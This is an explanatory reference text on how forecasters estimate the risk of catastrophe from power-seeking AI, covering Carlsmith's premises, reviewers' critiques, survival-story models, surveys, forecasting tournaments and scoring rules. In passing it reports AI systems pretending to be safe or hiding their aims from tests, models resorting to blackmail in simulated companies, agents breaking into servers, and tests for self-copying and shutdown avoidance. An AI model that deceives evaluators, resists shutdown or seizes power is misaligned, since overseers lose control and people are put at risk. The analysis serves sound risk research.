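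| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. He invites readers with other forecasts to use their own numbers.

He thinks the incentives in premise 2 are likely because many tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world. Those incentives could be missing if collections of narrow systems could do the same work. In his sense, an incentive can exist even if nobody wants the dangerous trait. If people buy tables and a factory can make only flammable ones, the factory has an incentive to make flammable tables.

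For premise 3 he sets a fairly modest standard of safety. A system only has to avoid unintended power-seeking in the situations it will meet, so one that would misbehave only if it commanded an army is safe enough if it never commands one. Developers can select systems that behave well in training, but they can't directly see or choose the goals behind the behaviour. But training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary tests should catch many problems before release. A system could pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being released and nobody noticed the pretence.

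A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments would have good reason to prevent the failures in premise 4. Carlsmith also expects smaller accidents to warn them first. He still thinks the premise is more likely than not, because some developers will be less careful than others and will pressure their rivals to take the same risks.

Premise 5 requires far more than a very expensive accident. After such an accident, people might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But if the first four premises were true, people would already have failed to respond adequately to warnings. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

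He rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Modest increases in the probabilities are enough to double the result. Raising premise 1 to 80%, premises 3 and 5 to 50% and premise 4 to 70% gives 10.6%.

Carlsmith also treated the original 5% as imprecise. When he put low and high estimates into every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

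### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the draft, and published twelve of the reviews. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote one of the most pessimistic, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

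| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about all three premises, but the first hardly affects the result. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's 65% for it and kept his own figures for the others, his estimate would still be 59%. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85%, his estimate would rise only from 5% to 6%. Nearly all of the gap comes from their disagreement about how hard it is to make these systems safe and whether people could stop the unsafe ones.

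Soares expects little warning because he thinks some abilities are useless until they are nearly complete. An AI with 90% of the design for a deadly microscopic machine would not have a machine 90% as deadly. He therefore doubts that AI systems will cause trillions of dollars of damage without wiping out humanity. Carlsmith answered that technologies usually work poorly at first and then improve. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and later ones crossed the Atlantic.

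Soares doubts that people would heed warnings even if there were any. The coronavirus pandemic cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith's example of nuclear power suggests the opposite, so past disasters can support either view of premise 5, depending on which ones the forecaster considers.

Other reviewers gave very low probabilities to individual steps, and one such number is enough to make the total very low. Someone who accepted five of Carlsmith's six figures but gave premise 3 a probability of 1% would put the total risk at about 0.13%.

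### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and disaster requires three steps. Each step independently has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The correct figure is 36.5%, because each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, and so that the next step will happen too.

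But if the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If the second step happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, almost three times the first answer. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

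The product also covers only the route that the premises describe. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. An AI might also gain control quietly, through lawful business and persuasion, without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI against other people, so his 5% isn't comparable with a P(doom) that includes them.

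Splitting a premise into more steps should not change the final estimate. A forecaster could split Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 into an 81% chance that such systems are possible and an 80% chance that they are affordable if possible, and the product would stay about the same. But people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so an author who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps. If people give each step 80%, ten steps produce a total of 11%, and twenty produce about 1%.

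### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake in which someone lists many steps that seem necessary for an event, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies these to conclude that the event is very unlikely. The conclusion can be wrong because some steps make others more likely, because some deserve probabilities close to 100%, or because the event could happen without some of them.

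Soares suspects that this happened to Carlsmith. He prefers the three-premise version because people who are pushed towards 50% on each premise would end up at 12.5% with three premises, but at about 1.5% with six. He also argues that the early steps are evidence about the later ones. The future usually surprises people, so if someone's first two predicted stages came true, their predictions about the remaining stages would deserve more trust.

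Carlsmith replied that some claims do need several things to be true. The chance that someone wins a lottery and is struck by lightning is small however one presents it. An AI catastrophe needs at least two things to happen, since people must build the AI and then fail to survive it, and he thinks three is close to the minimum. He agreed that "Eliezer is right about stuff" in general could link the steps, because a reader who saw one of Yudkowsky's predictions come true would have more reason to believe the next. But he saw no strong link in the world itself between, say, how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

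In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also pointed out that refusing to split up a claim has its own dangers. A person asked directly for the probability of an AI takeover may picture one vivid story and overlook how many things it requires. The same weakness led AI researchers to give a higher probability to catastrophe from loss of control than to catastrophe from AI in general.

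He checked his answer by rewriting the argument with three premises, and then rewriting it to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe. All the versions implied about a 5% chance of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent and admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Carlsmith mentions two further doubts, both reasons to lower the estimate. The argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks predictions of that type are generally wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI, which may have made him more worried than the evidence warrants. He tried to allow for both doubts but found it difficult. Correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy would instead raise his estimate.

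A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident for something so uncertain. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith was overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about the twenty horses in a race is 95% confident that any particular one will lose. Whether 95% is too high for AI catastrophe depends on whether catastrophe is one possible outcome among many or the one to expect unless people prevent it.

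### Whether catastrophe or survival needs every step

Suppose a chain has six steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If every step must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, the risk is 26%. If every step must go right for humanity to survive, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. The forecaster is equally moderate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of which outcome needs every step.

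Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, treats survival as the outcome that depends on a chain of conditions. He thinks ruin is disjunctive, meaning that it can come about in many separate ways, any one of which is enough. To avoid it, he argues, people must solve the technical problem of alignment, find a way to use AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and ensure that the organisation that builds it is run well enough to use it safely. He puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

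With only these three requirements, a forecaster can agree with him without being very pessimistic about any one of them. If each has a 46% chance of being met given the others, humanity has about a 10% chance of meeting all three.

This calculation assumes that failing any one requirement means certain ruin. When Soares used a similar list in his review, Carlsmith objected that people might survive without everything on it, for example because alignment turned out to be easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve. Even a modest chance of this lowers the risk estimate substantially. Suppose each of the three requirements has a 40% chance of being met, so that people meet all three 6.4% of the time. If they survive only in those cases, the risk is about 94%. If they also survive in 30% of the other cases, it falls to about 66%.

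*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival but has the opposite structure. It reduces the argument for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
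- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The first two stories make the first premise false, and the last two make the second premise false. Cappelen and colleagues compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese in which each slice has holes, but humanity is safe as long as one slice stops the danger. They estimate how likely each layer is to work if the ones before it have failed. If these probabilities are t, c, a and o, the probability of doom is

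P(doom) = (1 − t) · (1 − c) · (1 − a) · (1 − o)

Suppose a reader estimates a 30% chance of a technical plateau, a 20% chance of a lasting ban if there is no plateau, a 50% chance that alignment succeeds if neither happens, and a 40% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails too. The first premise then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and the second has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Multiplying the two gives a P(doom) of about 17%.

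Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to optimists, who would have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories of destruction. They raise a separate difficulty for each account of survival. A ban needs the whole world to agree, while every country and company has an incentive to cheat. Powerful AI systems might have goals that conflict with ours because resources are scarce and people plan to control the systems. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI systems become more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

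They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. Whether that is right depends on how much risk counts as significant. If four layers are equally reliable, P(doom) is 1% when each has a 68% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, and 0.1% when each has an 82% chance. A 68% chance is optimistic but hardly absurd, and someone who is 99% sure that one layer will work can put P(doom) at 1% or less without relying on the other three.

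The plateau stories are harder to believe over longer periods. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070. A ban with a 99.9% chance of lasting through any given year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, so their P(doom) is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

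Although this analysis emphasizes survival, it treats doom as the outcome that requires every step, as Carlsmith's does. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of working and any one of them is enough, the risk is about 6%. If humanity needs all four, as Soares thinks, the risk is about 94%. A reader can choose between these structures by asking what would happen if one safeguard failed and the others worked. A technical plateau would be enough on its own, because humanity would not need to solve alignment if AI never became powerful. But a well-run company would be little help if nobody knew how to align its systems. The truth probably combines the two structures, in which case both 6% and 94% are too extreme.

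Safeguards can also fail together. Fierce competition between countries, for example, would make a ban less likely and tempt companies to neglect oversight. Such links raise the risk if any one safeguard is enough, because the failures tend to coincide, but lower it if humanity needs all of them, because the successes also tend to coincide.

### Averaging over people who disagree

So far each premise has had a single probability. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that this hides how uncertain the inputs are. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund. The charitable fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its priorities.

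He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI would be invented and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers to each step gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AGI out of human control. When he asked directly for the total risk, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A program picked one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, and multiplied them. It repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric average of all the results.

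The totals come out low because a very low answer reduces the product by more than a very high answer can offset. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

A smaller example shows why the choice of average matters so much. Suppose an argument has two steps, and three people estimate the probability of each step at 90%, 50% and 1%. Multiplying every estimate for the first step by every estimate for the second gives nine products, which range from 0.01% to 81%.

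| Summary of the nine products | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (their sum divided by nine) | 22% |
| Geometric mean (the ninth root of their product) | 2.7% |
| Median (the middle one) | 0.9% |

All three results are correct. The median shows that most combinations give a low risk. The arithmetic mean is much higher because four of the nine products are 25% or more. If each product were equally likely to be the true risk, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 22%.

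The main problem with Bates's headline figure is that he gets it by averaging odds. He describes his simulated totals as worlds that we might live in, and a person who doesn't know which of several worlds is the real one should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you draw a ball from an urn with 1% red balls or one with 49%. Your chance of drawing red is 25%, but Bates's method gives about 9%. If a bet paid you $80 for a red ball and charged you $20 for any other colour, you would gain $5 on average by taking it, yet you would refuse it if you trusted the 9%.

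Bates reports an arithmetic mean of about 9.6% for his simulated totals, six times his headline figure. He defends the geometric average as a standard way of combining different people's forecasts, and there is some evidence that it works well for that purpose. But he says the full range of results matters more than any average. He is right that an average of 10% could hide uncertainty about whether the world is nearly safe or very dangerous, and that these two cases would call for different policies.

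Another criticism is that his program mixes different respondents' answers as if they disagreed about each step separately, when they more likely have different views of AI in general. For example, if an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99% to each, their totals are one in a million and 94%, and the arithmetic mean of those totals is 47%. If a program instead picks each step's probability at random from one or the other, the average total is only 2.6%, because nearly every combination contains some of the optimist's low numbers.

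Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are linked. When he kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Dropping the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question also raised the geometric mean, to about 7%.

The spread of the survey answers shows how much 42 volunteers disagree, not how many safe or dangerous worlds are possible. Bates accepts this and describes his result as a claim about what people interested in AI believe, after allowing for their uncertainty. His essay gives good reason to distrust a single figure like 18.7%, but it doesn't establish that the risk is probably below 3%.

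The survey does help show where people disagree. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts mostly gave similar answers to everyone else, except on whether a misbehaving AGI with some power would go on to disempower humanity. The experts averaged 76% on that question, and the whole group averaged 57%. That question is close to Carlsmith's premise 5, which was also a large part of his disagreement with Soares.

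### Which links people can measure

Bates hoped that a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk would produce a better structure than a single chain. Its researchers later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model. Users enter their own probabilities, and the model separates disagreement among experts from uncertainty about the outcome. This makes it easier to see what follows from an assumption, but somebody still has to supply the inputs.

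In some fields a risk modeller can get most of the inputs from records. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten cyberattacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If tests showed that an AI system doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected loss would rise to $400 million. The modeller would have to judge how well the tests reflect real attacks, but could later compare the prediction with actual losses.

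Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made the first two of Carlsmith's premises easier to assess. Researchers can test whether a system plans and how it handles unfamiliar problems, as they did when GPT-6 Astra played the games of ARC-AGI-3. Companies are already building agents that run for long periods with little supervision, which is fairly direct evidence of an incentive. If a reader keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the remaining premises, the risk is 7.9% with certainty about premise 1 and 9.9% with certainty about both.

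Substituting new numbers in this way is too simple if the date of arrival affects the later steps. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares said they would be much better. If the systems arrive early, people have less time to learn how to make them safe. Someone who raises the probability of premise 1 because progress has been fast should therefore consider raising the probability of premise 3 as well.

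Researchers can measure part of premise 3. Anthropic's researchers saw models resort to blackmail in simulated companies, and they could count how often this happened and then see whether a new training method made it rarer. But the premise concerns how future systems will behave in the situations they meet, including ones no tester thought of. The count would also be too low if a system hid its aims during the tests.

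Premise 4 has a clear threshold in dollars, so people could check it, but only after the damage. Smaller incidents give some idea of how such failures begin and how quickly people respond. Extrapolating from them to a trillion dollars in damage raises the same difficulty as extrapolating from deaths in terrorist attacks to human extinction, because no known law connects the small cases with the large ones.

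Premise 6 is largely a question of values, since it depends on how good a future without human control could be. Premise 5 is a factual claim, but the only complete test would be an actual struggle between humanity and a very capable AI. Tests of an AI's hacking or persuasion skills provide some evidence, but they don't show how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond. Raising Carlsmith's figure for premise 5 from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate, and no available experiment could show which figure is closer to the truth.

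## Forecasters' estimates and whether their skill can be tested

No experiment can show whether humanity would lose a struggle with a very capable AI, so some researchers have turned to people with a good record of predicting other things. Philip Tetlock studied forecasts of world events for twenty years and found that a few people are far more accurate than most, and sometimes more accurate than specialists. He calls them superforecasters and identifies them by their scores in forecasting tournaments. If their skill extends to AI, their estimates deserve attention even when the forecasters can't fully explain them.

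### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, and Tetlock helped to organise it. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 superforecasters and specialists took part. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading each other.

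In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers, explains that policymakers already rely on forecasts they never state. He says FRI wanted to record what experts and accurate forecasters believe, even though both groups might be wrong.

The table shows participants' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group answered at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter at or above the upper one.

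| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times their lower quartile. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models. Examples include the ideas that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

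Organisers normally wait to see what happens before rewarding forecasters, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict what the other forecasters will say. If everybody is trying to find the right answer, a forecaster should predict the others best by trying to find it too. For example, two people who must separately name the same height for Mount Everest will do best by trying to work out its real height. Researchers tried the method on the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

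Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's estimates works for AI. The method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. With so little evidence to study, effort may not help much, and anyone can now look up the medians from 2022. A forecaster who privately puts the risk at 5% but expects the others' median to stay near 0.4% would do best to answer 0.4% if her reward depends only on matching that median. The estimates could then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

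### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, and FRI wanted to know why. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find the source of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, and their article on it, "Belief Updating in AI-risk Debates", appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

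The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists. FRI found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

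The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But one reader of the summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because an estimate can move from 26% to 74% depending on whether survival or catastrophe requires every step.

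The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to a top crux to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 points.

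This partly follows from the rules of probability. Your current estimate of a risk must equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely you think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks there is a 10% chance that METR will make the finding. He can't expect his estimate to rise above 1.2% if it does, because 10% of 1.2% is already 0.12%. If he thought the finding would raise his estimate to 5%, his estimate today would have to be at least 0.5%. People who disagree this much are therefore unlikely to agree on a single question that would settle the matter.

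The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One possible demonstration came in 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) suggests that this break-in may be why Evan Hubinger's post drew so much attention. Breaking into servers is a harmful ability, but it doesn't show that a system can survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

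The groups agreed more closely on some other questions than on their headline figures. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). Their probabilities that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

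The two groups differed mainly over how fast the world can change. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Neither starting point came from evidence about AI, which helps to explain why eight weeks of discussing that evidence made so little difference.

One reader argued that if an argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. But FRI chose the superforecasters because they already disagreed strongly with the concerned group, so their resistance is less surprising, and supports the reader's point less, than if they had been picked at random. The concerned participants were just as hard to persuade, and they came from circles where a high estimate is normal.

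### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since put similar questions to its larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the panel's ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

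| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. Both optimists and pessimists explained the higher risk by saying that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts estimated the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when they were not asked to assume either pace, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

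The panel's estimates are much lower than Hubinger's. He puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%. The median expert puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at half that, even if progress is rapid. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate must think most of the panel is badly wrong, which is possible but needs an argument.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's early questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

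The panel was much more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability of about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, by that year.

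That is hard to reconcile with the study of 272 experts that MIT Sloan summarises, in which 18 separate risks each got a probability above 10% by 2030. The panel's threshold is easier to reach, so the two results are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely. Asking about risks one at a time probably raises the estimates, much as naming a cause did in the AI Impacts surveys.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also began publishing forecasts made by AI. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly forecast that combines the answers of several leading language models, each of which searches the web, chooses what to read and submits a probability with a short explanation. Harford reports that the combined forecast gives AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a tenth of humanity by 2030 and less than a 5% chance by 2050. It gives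 an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050.

According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI models now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less ordinary ones. The models' estimates roughly agree with the expert panel's, but this is weak support for either set of estimates, because a model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe may well find the panel's own figures.

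### What the forecasters got wrong

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and three of those were about performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, as one did in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome of each question.

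| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are closely linked because they all depend on how fast language models improve, so it would be fairer to count them as one or two surprises than as four. If they were independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, and by that measure the experts would have done 65 times better.

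Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

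In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, both groups predicted too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were closer than the specialists'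 on climate technology but further off on AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. The typical member of each group did no better than simple programs that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such programs predict well.

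A forecaster who underestimates how capable AI will be may not have underestimated the danger. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by putting the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 50% and the chance of extinction, if such AI exists, at 0.76%. If recent progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain, her estimate only doubles, to 0.76%. The same change would raise her estimate from 0.38% to the experts' 3% only if she had initially put the chance of powerful AI below 13%.

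By contrast, greater confidence that powerful AI would arrive would barely have changed the risk estimate of the sceptics in the 2023 study. They already gave it a 90% chance by 2100, so raising this to 100% would only take their estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate was low because they had doubts about what AI would do and how easily it could kill everyone, and test scores provide little evidence about either.

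The speed of progress may matter more. If the superforecasters of 2022 had implicitly assumed slow progress, and rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, their median would rise to about 1.9%. This is only a rough guide, because the factor of five comes from a different group and concerns a milder outcome than extinction. The sceptics' low estimates were also supported by the assumption that the world changes slowly, and the superforecasters' errors about AI are evidence against it. I would not conclude more than that, because the same assumption gave them more accurate forecasts of climate technology.

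The superforecasters have changed their minds about AI capabilities. In the 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' estimate.

### Whether a record would reveal exaggeration

Forecasters usually earn their reputation through scoring rules, which compare their probabilities with what happened. The Brier score is a penalty, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The same forecast scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry.

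Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such score can show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose forecaster A gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and forecaster B gives it one in a million. If no catastrophe happens, A's Brier penalty is larger by only 0.0001. If they also forecast an election, and A gives the winner 70% while B gives 60%, A's penalty on that question is smaller by 0.07, a difference 700 times as large. A could therefore have the better overall score while greatly exaggerating the risk of catastrophe.

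They support this with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows and reports every true probability. Forecaster G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, and so overstates the probability of every rarer event. Although F is the better forecaster, they find that it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the better Brier score.

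To see why the numbers are so large, let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. For an event with a true probability p below ε, G's expected Brier penalty exceeds F's by (ε − p)². For all other events the two forecasts are the same. Averaged over every question, the difference is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3

or about one in three million. Luck makes individual scores vary by far more than this. If F happens to face more surprising elections than G, F will look worse, and it takes an enormous number of questions for such luck to even out.

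But this calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. In a tournament, people usually answer the same ones, so most of the luck affects both scores equally. On 99% of the questions, F and G give identical forecasts and so receive identical scores. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the following calculation is this reference's own.

On a shared question with p below ε, G's penalty exceeds F's by

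D = (ε − o)² − (p − o)²

Usually the event doesn't happen and G loses slightly. Occasionally it does, and G gains for having been closer. Over all the questions, the mean of D is still ε³/3, but its variance is now only about

∫₀^ε 4p(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3

For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead after N questions, the expected lead must be z = 1.645 times its standard error. This gives

N = z² · (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 3z²/ε²

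With ε = 0.01, N is about 81,000, roughly 12 million times smaller than a trillion. With the logarithmic score, N is similar, at about 108,000.

Most of these questions are still wasted, because F and G disagree only about events rarer than 1%. If every question concerns such an event, the mean and the variance of D are both a hundred times larger, and the formula becomes

N = 3z²/ε

or about 812. G gives each of these 812 events a 1% chance and so expects about eight of them to happen. The true average probability is 0.5%, so F expects about four. The figure of 812 is rough because the result depends on so few events, but an organiser can certainly ask that many questions. AI forecasters don't get tired, so they could easily answer 81,000.

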